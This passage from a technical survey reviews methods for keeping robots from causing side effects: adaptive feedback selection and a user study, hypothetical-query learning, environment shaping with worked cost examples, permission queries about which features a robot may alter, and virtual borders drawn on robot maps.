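| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive, December 2024 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive, February 2026 | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Perfect knowledge | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

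Only the figures for the adaptive method changed between versions. The older figure, 49.2, had a standard error of 13.7, so it was a very rough estimate. With the newer figure, the cost of the robot's trip through the city is 79% higher than for the untaught robot and 26% higher than for the robot with perfect knowledge. These differences make it hard to agree with Anand and Saisubramanian that the method does not substantially affect task performance.

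The planner is partly responsible because it gives the penalty and the task cost equal weight and has no limit on slack, so the robot will make up to five extra moves to avoid one patch of dry grass. The robot with perfect knowledge uses the same weights, and no robot can achieve a lower combined cost. The adaptive robot's 13 additional moves must therefore have outweighed the harm they prevented. It may have overestimated some of the harm, because plain approval, correction and demonstration all record mild harm as severe.

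These worlds are also easy to learn. In the city, the robot has to distinguish only three kinds of ground. If answers there use as much of the budget as in the workshop paper, a budget of 400 allows 44 to 80 rounds, which seems generous. More clusters generally improved the results, but the number of useful clusters cannot exceed the number of combinations of features. The clusters use the same features that determine the harm, so the method depends on the designer having included those features, as the pushing-only robot showed.

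#### The order of the formats

The 2024 experiments also tested formats alone and in pairs. Corrections were the best single format, but combining formats generally helped, and the order mattered. In box-pushing, where the robot could avoid all harm by wrapping the box, demonstrations followed by corrections led to less harm with a smaller budget. In the vase room, where some harm was unavoidable, the robot did better with corrections first. In the workshop's box-pushing task, corrections also worked better before approvals than after them.

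This is surprising, because a random forest trained on a given set of labels does not depend on the order in which they arrived. The order must have affected the labels themselves, perhaps because early answers changed which states the robot asked about next, or because later labels replaced earlier ones. Since the best order is hard to work out in advance, it is sensible to let the robot decide as it goes.

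#### When the cheapest feedback teaches nothing

Gaze feedback takes almost no effort to give, but results from the game Freeway show its limits. The robot labelled an action as safe if it matched the direction of the player's gaze. The workshop paper reports that the resulting model had high overall accuracy but scored zero for detecting severe harm. The game had about 300,000 harmless states and 4,000 harmful ones, so a model that always predicts "safe" would be right 98.7% of the time.

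Freeway also breaks the method's assumption that the robot's model contains everything it needs for the task. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back, so the harm delays the task. The untaught chicken's task cost was 61,661, compared with 1,727 for the adaptive method. The February 2026 article no longer includes the game.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

The February 2026 article adds a test with thirty people, aged 18 to 72, who each spent about an hour with a robot arm. The arm carried a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles on it. Hitting a glass vase with the toy counted as mild harm, and hitting it with the box counted as severe harm.

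Participants first practised approval, correction, demonstration and ranking. For each, they rated how likely they would be to answer and how much effort it took. The robot used these ratings for ψ and C, so nobody had to invent the values this time. Each person then taught the robot in four ways, in varying order, and watched it work after each one:

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Standard error |
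|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive formats, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 |

The full method differs from the two reduced versions by a large margin, which is good evidence that it helps to choose both the states and the format. The gap between the full method and reward inference is smaller than one standard error. The reward-inference robot has a standard error of zero, meaning it received a penalty of exactly 5 with every participant, so we can calculate a paired test from the published figures. The p-value is about 0.34, so the difference could easily be chance.

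The adaptive robot was also less consistent. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of 6.6, which is possible only if some people's robots did worse than 5. An owner might prefer a robot that reliably bumps one cardboard box to one that usually hits nothing but occasionally smashes a vase.

Participants found all the methods fairly easy. On a workload scale from 1 to 7, the adaptive method scored 2.34 and reward inference 2.64, but this difference was not significant. The only significant difference between methods was that participants rated questions about random states as less work than reward inference (p = 0.033). Anand and Saisubramanian still take the ratings as support for their claim that adaptive questions reduce workload.

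Participants did rate its robot as more competent than the ones taught by either reduced version, but they were less positive about the questions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.14 when asked whether the robot had asked about the situations that mattered, and 3.79 when asked whether the formats suited them. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, although the article treats them as signs of agreement.

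The researchers also defined what counted as harm in advance, so participants were passing on a rule they had been given. Owners teaching their own preferences would probably be less consistent. Anand and Saisubramanian acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead the robot and leave correcting for it to future work.

### Asking about things that have not happened

These participants approved or ranked actions by watching clips from a simulator, so the robot could learn that they objected to breaking a vase without breaking a real one. But the researchers had already modeled the table, the obstacles and the arm in the simulator, which nobody will do for every home.

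A robot can instead learn its own simulator from recordings of safe behaviour, and use it to invent situations to ask about. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced this method, known as ReQueST. The robot looks for the imagined trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ).

J(τ) measures how useful the person's answer about trajectory τ would be. A natural choice for J is how much several reward models trained on the same labels disagree about the trajectory. The learned simulator gives the probability p(τ), which measures how realistic the trajectory is, and λ sets how much realism matters.

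To see what λ does, suppose the robot is choosing among three imagined deliveries:

| Imagined delivery | J | log p | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route over bare floor | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Box dragged over the rug | 3 | −6 | 3 | 2.4 | −3 |
| Box passing through a wall | 5 | −40 | 5 | 1 | −35 |

When λ, the weight on realism, is 0.1, the robot asks about the rug. With no weight on realism, it asks about the box in the wall, which no owner could judge sensibly, and with too much it asks about the route it always takes.

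The 2019 method uses four versions of J and generates one trajectory for each. The person labels the states in these trajectories, the robot retrains its reward models, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the models' predictions. The robot searches over a compressed description of each state instead of the raw image, which reduces computation and makes the results more realistic.

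Asking about imagined situations is most valuable when harm is rare. In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, a person would have had to watch for 110 days to collect 120 examples of a catastrophe from a system that had already learned to avoid it. If a simulator could produce 120 recognisable examples, a person could judge them in 96 seconds, at the same rate of 0.8 seconds each.

The 2019 study left open whether this could work with realistic images and real people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a task in which an agent collects objects in a 3D world it sees in first person. Human contractors provided all the data, including the safe trajectories used to train the simulator. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

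That is a large improvement, but it took place in a virtual world, and a tenth of the harm remained. A simulator trained only on safe behaviour also has to show events that are missing from its training data. If no recording includes a dirty box on a rug, the simulated rug will probably stay clean. The owner can still object, because they know what a dirty box does to a rug, but they cannot object to harm they would recognise only from its results, such as a scratch from a rough edge they have never noticed.

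### Using the same label again

The robot can use each of the owner's labels more than once. It can turn a single correction into many comparisons by assuming that the person's movement was better than small variations on it. Tian and colleagues similarly used 20 human rankings to produce 200 artificial ones. But the artificial rankings contained no new information about the person, only what the reward model had learned from the first 20, including its mistakes.

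A stored label can also go out of date. If the owner replaces a delicate rug with a washable one, the robot still sees a rug and still avoids it. Adaptive feedback selection asks at least one question about every cluster in each round, which would help the robot catch such changes if it keeps asking occasionally after it has learned its task.

### Letting a machine answer

A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, could also save the owner's time by judging the robot's behaviour. Anand and Saisubramanian cite research from 2023 in which such a model was pretrained on many unrelated videos. It could then turn a single demonstration or a description in words into an approximate reward. With a model like this, the owner might only have to write "keep the box off the rug". None of the experiments with adaptive feedback selection used such a model to provide the labels.

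Machine labels may be cheap, but collecting more of them does not remove a consistent error. If a model mistakes the rug for a patterned floor, it will probably do so every time, so 10,000 labels would be no more accurate than ten.

The owner can catch such errors by checking a few well-chosen labels. In the earlier room, 4% of pushes are on the rug. If the model labels all of those as harmless and the owner checks 20 pushes at random, there is a 44% chance that none of the 20 is on the rug. Checking one push on each type of floor would reveal the error. So a robot could let the model answer most of its questions and use clusters to decide which answers its owner should check.

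Some errors have nothing to do with vision. Passengers disagree about hard braking, for example, so a model that labeled it the same way for everyone would be wrong for many of them, however well it represented the scene. The robot still has to ask the passenger when people disagree like this.

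## How can people make a robot safer by changing its surroundings?

An owner can cover a rug with a protective sheet instead of answering a robot's questions about it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein developed a procedure for this kind of help, called environment shaping. A person looks at what the robot plans to do, chooses a change to the room that prevents enough harm to be worth making, and checks that the robot can still do its task.

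### Older reasons for changing the environment

People changed environments to help machines well before anyone did it to reduce side effects. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) changed the environment to speed up learning. *Shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits Randløv with the first formal account of "training wheels", temporary changes to how a system moves.

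In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) used reduced weight as training wheels for a real robot leg that was learning to hop fast. The leg had to learn two control settings. At its full weight of 600 grams, only 20% of the possible combinations earned any reward, so the leg could start with settings that gave it nothing to learn from. At 415 grams, 46% of the combinations earned a reward. The leg learned at 415 grams, then at 505 grams and finally at full weight, typically in about ten minutes. Training wheels can be removed once the robot has learned, but a protective sheet has to stay on the rug for as long as the robot makes deliveries, because the robot never learns to avoid the rug.

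*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) sets out a framework for people who cannot redesign a machine but can make limited changes to the place where it works. In one of its examples, people put obstacles in a robot's way or change the lighting so that it plans differently. The framework also allows people to change nothing, an option that environment shaping keeps.

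A related field, goal recognition design, rearranges an environment so that an observer can tell early where a robot is going. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid and is heading for one of the two top corners. The robot can move up four times before anyone can tell which corner it is heading for. If the observer blocks the first move upwards, the robot has to turn left or right at once, which reveals its goal. It can still reach either corner by a route as short as the blocked one.

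Most research of this kind only takes options away from the robot, although *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also lets the designer open blocked cells. Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) redesigned environments to improve a robot's performance, and tested their method partly on a vacuum cleaning task.

The examples from outside the laboratory, such as the Amazon warehouse changes reported in 2019, are also about performance. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite proposals from 2014 to 2020 for changing roads, including traffic signs with barcodes and a plan by Michigan to redesign a stretch of road for self-driving cars. The Michigan road was still a plan in 2020, so it shows interest in changing roads for robots but doesn't show whether the change would work.

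### How environment shaping works

The person and the robot share little information. Both use the same description of the environment, such as a map, and the robot shows the person sample trajectories. The person does not see the robot's model, and the robot receives no information about harm.

The person starts with a finite list of changes they are prepared to make. One change can have several steps, such as moving a table and then removing the rug, and the list always includes "no change". No change may move the robot's starting point or its goal, since that would give it a different task. The robot's slack, δ_A, is the most its task performance may worsen after a change, compared with the original room. The person's tolerance, δ_D, is the most harm they will accept.

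Let H(π, E) be the total penalty for the harm when the robot follows policy π in environment E, and let C(ω) be the cost of making change ω. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The robot finds the best policy for its task and shows the person some trajectories.
2. From these, the person works out what the robot does in each state and estimates H. If H is no more than δ_D, they stop.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the highest utility, U(ω) = [H(π, E) − H(π, E after ω)] − C(ω). This is the reduction in harm minus the cost.
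4. The robot plans again using the changed map. If it can no longer reach its goal within the slack, it returns no trajectories, and the person undoes the change and tries the next best one. If it can, they go back to step 2.

The procedure ends when the harm is within the person's tolerance, when they have tried every change, or when "no change" has the highest utility because everything else would cost more than the harm it prevents. The person then keeps whichever of the tested rooms had the least harm. (The 2021 pseudocode returns the last room instead, which could be a worse one. The 2022 version corrects this.)

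Each test starts from the original room, so the person can combine changes only if the list includes the combination as a single change.

The robot always takes the best route for its task in the room it is in, and the slack only determines which rooms are acceptable. When the robot has instead learned a penalty from feedback, it uses its slack to be careful.

Saisubramanian and colleagues say that, unlike their method of learning from feedback, shaping the environment can deal with non-Markovian harm because the person judges whole trajectories.

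### Three ways to save a rug

In the box-pushing experiments, the robot receives a penalty of 5 for each rug cell it drags its box over. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell, moving a vase costs 1, and all other changes cost 0.2 per cell.

Suppose the robot's route crosses four cells of a 12-cell rug and the robot never slips. The harm is 4 × 5 = 20, and the person considers these options:

| Change | Cost | Harm prevented on the current route | Utility |
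|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the rug with a protective sheet | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Block off the rug | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Remove the rug | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 | 20 | 15.2 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sheet and the barrier have the same utility. If the person tries the barrier first, the robot needs another route to its goal. With a slack of zero, any detour is too long, so the robot returns no trajectories. The person then takes the barrier down and tries the sheet. The robot keeps its old route, the harm falls to zero, and the procedure stops.

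Now suppose the slack is large enough for the detour. If the person tries the barrier first, the robot can reach its goal without harm, so the procedure stops. Every delivery will then take longer, although a sheet for the same price would not have slowed the robot down. The formula counts the person's costs but ignores the robot's time as long as the robot stays within its slack. An owner who cares about both should keep the slack at zero until they have tried the changes that don't alter the route.

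The utility is also only a prediction, because step 3 assumes that the robot will keep its current policy. A barrier around the rug might send the robot into a vase, so the person estimates the harm again after the robot plans its new route. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe the procedure as a game in which the two players take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move without knowing the other's payoffs.

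#### What the prices mean

The formula subtracts a cost from a penalty, so both must be in the same units. Using the same units is easier to defend here than it was for delivery time and cleaning costs, because the same person puts up with the dirty rug and does the work of covering it. That person still has to decide how many dirty cells are as bad as an afternoon of moving furniture.

People can also spread the cost of a change over many runs. If the sheet's cost of 2.4 is spread over 100 deliveries, it comes to 0.024 per delivery, and the cost of removing the rug comes to 0.048. The utilities are then 19.98 and 19.95 per delivery, so the difference in cost hardly matters. Spreading the cost makes most sense for a robot that repeats one task in one place.

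### When the list is long

The researchers gave the person 24 possible changes for box-pushing. In the worst case, the robot has to plan again for each one. The person can limit this by setting a budget, b, for the number of changes to test. A second algorithm then compares the changes in pairs and, if two lead to similar rooms, drops the more expensive one, repeating this until b changes are left.

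The experiments measured similarity by Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the facts in two descriptions that the descriptions do not have in common:

distance = 1 − (facts in both) / (facts in either).

For example, suppose the map lists the surface of each of the 225 cells in the room. The maps for a room with a covered rug and a room with no rug match on 213 cells and differ on 12. Together they contain 213 + 12 + 12 = 237 distinct facts, so the distance is 1 − 213/237, or about 0.10. If the threshold for "similar" is 0.15, the algorithm drops the option of removing the rug and keeps the option of covering it with a sheet, which costs less.

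That is a sensible choice, but the distance between the covered room and the original room is also 0.10. "No change" is on the list and costs nothing, so the algorithm as published could choose it over the sheet. Leaving "no change" out of the comparison would prevent this. More generally, the comparison doesn't account for harm. A sheet with a hole in it produces almost the same map as an intact one and probably costs less, so the algorithm could choose it instead.

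In the box-pushing tests, a budget of three changes reduced harm about as well as the full list. After seeing two trajectories, the person had to test one change with or without the budget, but after 100 they had to test six from the full list or three with the budget. The study includes no explanation for the increase, but more trajectories probably revealed harm that the first choice had not dealt with.

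The budget limited the person more in the driving simulation, where potholes cause the harm. With the full list of changes, the person could eliminate the harm after seeing ten trajectories, but with a budget of four changes, the harm fell and never disappeared.

### What the procedure guarantees

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define four properties that a change can have:

- A change is **admissible** if the robot can still complete its task within the slack and the harm is no greater than in the original room.
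- It is **proper** if it is admissible and also brings the harm within the person's tolerance.
- It is **robust** if the harm stays within that tolerance for every policy the slack allows, whichever one the robot follows.
- It is **policy-preserving** if the robot's policy stays the same.

The table applies these to the rug, with a tolerance of zero.

| Change | Admissible | Proper | Robust | Policy-preserving |
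|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Move the rug off the robot's route | Yes | Yes | Only if no other permitted route crosses it | Yes |
| Block off the rug, with enough slack for the detour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cover or remove the rug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More slack makes it easier for a change to be admissible but harder for it to be robust. With no slack, the rug only has to be clear of the shortest routes. If the robot may take routes that are 25% longer, there are many more places where the rug could get dirty.

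Covering only the four cells on the robot's route would cost 0.8 and have a utility of 19.2, higher than any in the earlier table. But in the experiments the robot slides to the right on one move in ten. Over four moves, it has a 34% chance of sliding at least once, possibly onto an uncovered part of the rug.

#### Why the result is always admissible

The person starts with the original room as the best so far. They replace it only with a room where the robot has shown it can do its task within the slack and where they estimate less harm. If they find no such room, they keep the original, so the final room cannot be worse than the original on either count.

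The argument depends on the estimates of harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume in their analysis that the person knows the robot's exact policy and tests the full list of changes. A real person sees only a few trajectories. If the robot does a kind of harm on one run in 20, the person has a 77% chance of not seeing it in five independent runs, and could then choose a room that looks better but is worse.

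#### Why it is not always proper

The list may not contain any change that reduces the harm enough, or such a change may cost more than it is worth. The second case can easily arise with the costs in the driving simulation. The penalty for driving fast over a pothole is 2 if it is shallow and 5 if it is deep. Filling a pothole costs 2, and lowering the speed limit in a zone costs 0.5 for each pothole there.

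Suppose a car makes 30 fast moves to reach its destination, ten of them in a zone with three deep potholes and three shallow ones. It hits all three deep potholes and two of the shallow ones. Each deep pothole it hits adds 5 to the harm and each shallow one adds 2, so the total is 3 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 19. The slack is 25%, the tolerance is zero, and there is no short way round the zone.

A lower speed limit has the highest utility, 19 − 3 = 16. But a slow move has a cost of 2 instead of 1, which would raise the cost of the trip from 30 to 40. The slack allows only 37.5, so the person has to undo the change. Filling the deep potholes has a utility of 15 − 6 = 9, and filling all six has a utility of 19 − 12 = 7, so the person fills only the deep ones, which leaves a harm of 4. Removing that harm by filling the three shallow potholes would add a cost of 6, so "no change" now has the highest utility.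 The procedure stops, even though the remaining harm is more than the person wanted to tolerate.

This doesn't seem like a failure, because filling the shallow potholes would cost the person 6 and prevent a harm of only 4. If two identical cars drove the same route, the shallow potholes would do a harm of 8 and be worth filling.

### Why some changes leave the robot's plan alone

Policy-preserving changes are the most useful because the robot does its task exactly as before and needs no slack. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a change is policy-preserving if it affects none of the features the robot's policy depends on.

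The robot's planner finds the best policy given the features in its model, such as the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box and which cells are blocked. The model has no feature for whether a sheet covers the rug. Covering the rug therefore doesn't change the planner's inputs, so it produces the same policy as before.

The proof also assumes that the planner has a fixed rule for choosing between equally good policies. An open room may have dozens of shortest routes. A planner that chose among them at random could send the box along a new route after its owner had covered the rug, or even when nothing had changed.

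In the box-pushing experiments, every change on the list was policy-preserving except blocking off the rug and vase area. In the driving simulation, filling a pothole was policy-preserving, but lowering the speed limit was not.

Whether a change to the room affects a robot's plan depends on what the robot can detect. A robot that cannot tell a rug from bare floor learns very little from feedback about rugs, but for the same reason its owner can cover or move the rug without affecting its plan. A robot that can tell the difference might have learned that it moves more slowly on rugs, and it could choose a new route once the rug is gone. Features that help a robot learn from feedback can therefore make its response to a change in the room harder to predict.

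The proof also applies only to the robot's plan. If the sheet is slippery, a robot with no feature for the floor will plan the same route and may skid along it. A guarantee about the task itself requires the robot's model of its own movement to stay as accurate as it was before the change.

### Varying the two tolerances

In the driving simulation, Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from zero to 25% of the best possible trip cost, and the person's tolerance from zero to 25% of the original harm. The person saw 100 trajectories each time. Raising the slack reduced harm the most, and at 25% slack the car did no harm, whatever the person's tolerance. The trip cost also depended mostly on the slack.

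Filling every pothole, which is on the list, would let the car avoid the potholes' effects without using slack, although the researchers say it must slow down or take a longer route, both of which require slack. Cost is probably why the potholes were not filled. Filling a shallow pothole costs exactly as much as the harm of driving over it once, so it never has a positive utility for a single car that passes once per trip. A lower speed limit costs a quarter as much per pothole, but it uses up slack.

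The effect of the person's tolerance is harder to understand. With a slack of 15%, harm fell considerably when the tolerance was 15% or more. But a higher tolerance lets the procedure stop sooner, so one would expect at least as much harm to remain. The study does not discuss this discrepancy.

For box-pushing, a two-page summary by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein gives the slack as 25%, while the 2022 article gives zero. This difference should not affect the results much, since the person usually chose policy-preserving changes, which need no slack.

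### Would people do it?

Environment shaping is useful only if people are willing to rearrange things for a robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked about this in the same survey that measured tolerance of side effects. They had 500 people answer screening questions about their English and their familiarity with AI, and invited 300 of them to the main survey. They discarded incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, which left the 180 valid responses per setting. (Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk about this research, gives 183.)

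| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Put a protective sheet on the surface | Install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed |
| Willing to make it | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Of those, willing to buy it | 64.39%, at $10 | 62.04%, at $50 |
| Willing to buy it, as a share of everyone | About 48% | About 57% |

The last row is calculated from the published percentages. It is less encouraging than the row above, because about half of the respondents would not buy a sheet for $10 if the manufacturer did not supply one. The researchers conclude that many users will pay for shaping if it is affordable compared with the price of the system.

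The robots were imaginary, so nobody actually covered a surface or paid for anything. Agreeing to buy a $50 sensor is easier in a questionnaire than in real life, and the survey did not measure how many people would follow through, or would put the sheet back after washing it.

The question about the car also has little to do with the changes in the driving simulation. Road authorities are the ones who lower speed limits and fill potholes, and the survey did not ask any of them. It offered respondents an accessory for their own car, and a driver's willingness to buy a sensor does not show willingness to pay for road repairs. The accessory could still count as a change to the environment, since reinforcement learning researchers, as Heim and colleagues point out, use the word for everything outside the learning system's direct control, including the robot's own body.

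According to the talk, respondents were also willing to give feedback and mark out safe areas, so the survey does not show that people prefer changing the room. Saisubramanian describes feedback as the simplest way for people to interact with the system.

### What the person has to know

No real person chose any of the changes in the experiments. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave to future work whether people would pick the same changes as their algorithm. In practice, the procedure requires quite a lot of the person.

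#### A list of changes

The algorithm can recommend only changes on a list that somebody has already written. The studies assume that this list exists and that the person has the skills to make every change on it. But an owner who can roll up a rug may not be able to take a door off its hinges, and the algorithm has no model of what the owner can do. Programs that search for useful changes would help with writing the list, and virtual boundaries would help owners who lack the skills for physical changes, because nobody has to build them.

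A long list of changes also takes time to test. The robot has to plan again for each change, which can be slow if its model is large, and the person has to look at the new trajectories. When a change fails, the procedure removes it from the list but learns nothing else from it. Zhang and colleagues used such failures to narrow down the agent's possible preferences and abilities, discarding those that did not fit how the agent responded to the last change. But their method requires the person to know how the agent turns its preferences into decisions. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume no knowledge of the robot's model, and say that generalising from one change to another is difficult without it.

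#### A robot they can predict

To estimate the harm, the person has to work out the robot's policy from its trajectories. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this is feasible because the person assigns the task and knows roughly what the robot can do, but they acknowledge that people would need some insight into the robot's behaviour to predict it with confidence. Prediction is much easier for a robot that pushes boxes in straight lines than for a car in traffic.

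People also can't easily tell in advance whether a change is policy-preserving, because that depends on the features in the robot's model, which the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner has no way to look up. The owner can move the rug and watch what happens, but a few test runs don't prove that the change is policy-preserving.

#### What else happens in the room

The procedure checks one robot doing one task, so a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or cause new side effects. The sheet that protects the rug from the box could get caught in a vacuum cleaner's brushes, and a barrier around the rug would keep the vacuum cleaner from cleaning it. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot repeats the same task. To cover several tasks, the person would need to know how the robot behaves in each one and how much slack each allows.

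Even a temporary change can disrupt other robots that share the space but have different jobs. The people who live there also have to walk around any added barrier, and the algorithm accounts for that inconvenience only if someone included it when setting the penalty for each change.

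## What else can people tell a robot about its environment?

An owner who knows what the robot should leave alone may not want a barrier in the living room. The owner can convey much of that knowledge without moving furniture, by listing what the robot may alter, marking off part of its map or giving it a rule in ordinary language. If someone has to move things, a program can help choose which ones.

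### What the robot may alter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a cautious way for a robot to use incomplete instructions. The paper describes a room by its features, such as whether each carpet is clean, where each box stands and whether each door is open. The robot may change free features and must never change locked ones. If it doesn't know whether a feature is free or locked, it treats the feature as locked. It then looks for the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

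In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. The other routes lead past some boxes, which the robot can move or walk around, and then through a closed door. If the owner has said nothing about carpets, boxes or doors, the robot has no safe route and must stay where it is.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) lets such a robot ask about one feature at a time, for example whether it may move a certain box. The robot asks only if it has no safe plan, and it stops once it finds one. If it learns that none exists, it tells the owner that it cannot do the task safely. This method therefore puts safety before the task, the reverse of the feedback method. One answer about a carpet also covers every move across it, whereas a feedback label covers one action in one state.

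#### Which question should come first?

Suppose a robot can deliver its box by two routes, and both go through a closed door. Beyond the door, one route crosses a rug, which the robot would dirty, and the other requires it to push a chair aside. The robot assigns a 50% probability to being allowed to open the door, and 60% each to being allowed to dirty the rug and to move the chair.

The robot might ask about the rug first, because the owner is more likely to say yes, but that answer is useless until the robot has also asked about the door. If it keeps asking about the most likely permission on the most likely route, it needs 2.24 questions on average.

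Asking about the door first is better. A no ends the matter, because both routes need the door. After a yes, the robot asks about the rug, and it asks about the chair only if the rug is locked. The average is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

The probabilities and averages come from an example by Zhang and colleagues, who use abstract features instead of a door, a rug and a chair.

Finding the best order becomes very slow as the number of features grows, so they score each feature by how much an answer would settle. The robot has a safe plan if two conditions hold: the door is free, and either the rug or the chair is free. It has no safe plan if each of the two routes includes something locked. A feature's score is

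(chance it is free × share of conditions it would meet) + (chance it is locked × share of routes it would rule out).

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The rug and the chair each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

This simple score can mislead the robot when there is probably no safe plan. If the chances are 90% for the door and 10% each for the rug and the chair, the door scores highest, at 0.55 against 0.50. But the rug and the chair are probably both locked, and the robot can confirm this by asking only about those two. Starting with the rug takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when starting with the door. A slower scoring method, which estimates how many questions will remain after each answer, gets this case right.

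In simulations with 10 to 14 randomly placed carpets, both approximate methods needed close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, calculating each best question exactly took about 41 seconds, while the approximate methods took far less time.

#### When the robot already has a safe plan

A safe plan may still be unnecessarily slow. In the 2018 study, a robot with such a plan may interrupt its owner once to ask about a limited number of features.

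First, the robot leaves out features that could not affect its plan. In the switch example, the best plan would never change one box and one door, whatever the owner said about the other features, because they are too far out of the way. The robot then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another.

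Suppose the robot's safe route takes 20 moves. A route over a carpet would take 10, and one that involves moving a box would take 14. The robot may ask about only one of them.

| Question | Worst case | Result | Result with the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | Carpet locked, box free | 20 moves | 14 moves | 6 |
| May I move the box? | Box locked, carpet free | 20 moves | 10 moves | 10 |

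The robot asks whether it may dirty the carpet. It needs no probabilities to choose this question, which is useful in a new house, but it may waste its only question on a carpet that almost no owner would let it dirty.

An owner's permission can also come with conditions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a door that the robot may open as long as it closes the door afterward. Closing it takes only one extra move, so the robot gains little by asking whether the door may stay open, and under their method it asks about the carpet instead.

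#### What the robot has to know already

The robot in these studies has a complete model of what its actions change. It can predict that crossing a carpet will dirty the carpet, and only needs to find out whether the owner minds. That is a large assumption, since the robot's model did not include the harm in most of the earlier examples. A robot with no feature for the state of the carpet cannot lock that state, and will drag its box across without asking. The safety guarantee therefore covers only the effects included in the robot's model.

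The robot also assumes that it can't learn about one feature from an answer about another. An owner who wants one white rug kept clean probably wants the matching one kept clean too, so the robot may ask more questions than it needs to. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features known to be related, such as all the boxes in a room.

Locking is also too strict for a robot that sometimes slips. If one move in ten takes it a cell to the right, it can never walk with a locked rug on its right, because any move there might take it onto the rug. The 2020 study suggests replacing the ban with a limit on how often the robot may enter such states. The owner then has to choose the limit, which is harder than saying yes or no.

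### Areas marked as forbidden

An owner can also keep a robot off a rug without explaining that it is a rug. Many household robots navigate with an occupancy grid, a map whose cells record how likely each spot is to contain an obstacle. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, let people add obstacles that exist only on the map. The person supplies three things:

- a line or closed shape on the floor, which forms the border
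- a point on the side of the border that the rule applies to
- a number from 0 to 1 for how firmly the robot should treat that area as occupied

The program changes the value of every cell connected to the chosen point and leaves the rest of the map alone. The robot then plans its routes as usual and goes round the marked area as it would a wall.

Older products did the same job with magnetic strips on the floor or infrared beacons. These clutter the room and allow only boundaries of certain sizes and shapes. Drawing boundaries on the robot's map avoids the clutter, but people find it hard to match a point on a nearly featureless map to a point in the room.

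#### How fast and how accurate are people?

Sprute and colleagues asked 15 people with little knowledge of robots to fence off a 2 by 1.25 metre carpet in three ways. They could lead the robot round the carpet with printed markers, lead it with a laser pointer, or use a tablet that showed the border over a live picture of the room.

| Method | Average time | Average overlap with the true area |
|---|---|---|
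| Printed markers | 129 s | 65.5% |
| Laser pointer | 112 s | 66.4% |
| Tablet | 40 s | 68.5% |

The tablet was faster because nobody had to wait for the robot to drive along the border, and its accuracy was about the same. Practice helped with both. One man who completed 50 runs with the tablet on various shapes averaged 27 seconds and an overlap of 85.3%.

The overlap is the area that the drawn and true shapes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It does not show whether the person drew the border too large or too small. A border drawn 16 centimetres too far out on every side would score about 68.5%, and so would one drawn 13 centimetres too far in. The larger border keeps the carpet clean but makes the detour slightly longer, while the smaller one leaves almost a third of the carpet unprotected. An owner who knows this can draw the border larger than the carpet to be safe.

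Some of the tablet's error came from its setup rather than from the user. Someone had to align the tablet's map with the robot's map by hand, and a small mistake in the alignment rotated every border. Sprute and colleagues acknowledge that this step is unsuitable for non-experts.

#### Marking the wrong side

*Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) returns to the laser pointer and adds cameras to the room, so that the robot no longer has to follow the light along the whole border. Fifteen people each did three jobs with and without the cameras: closing off a room, fencing off a carpet and confining a vacuum cleaner to a dirty corner.

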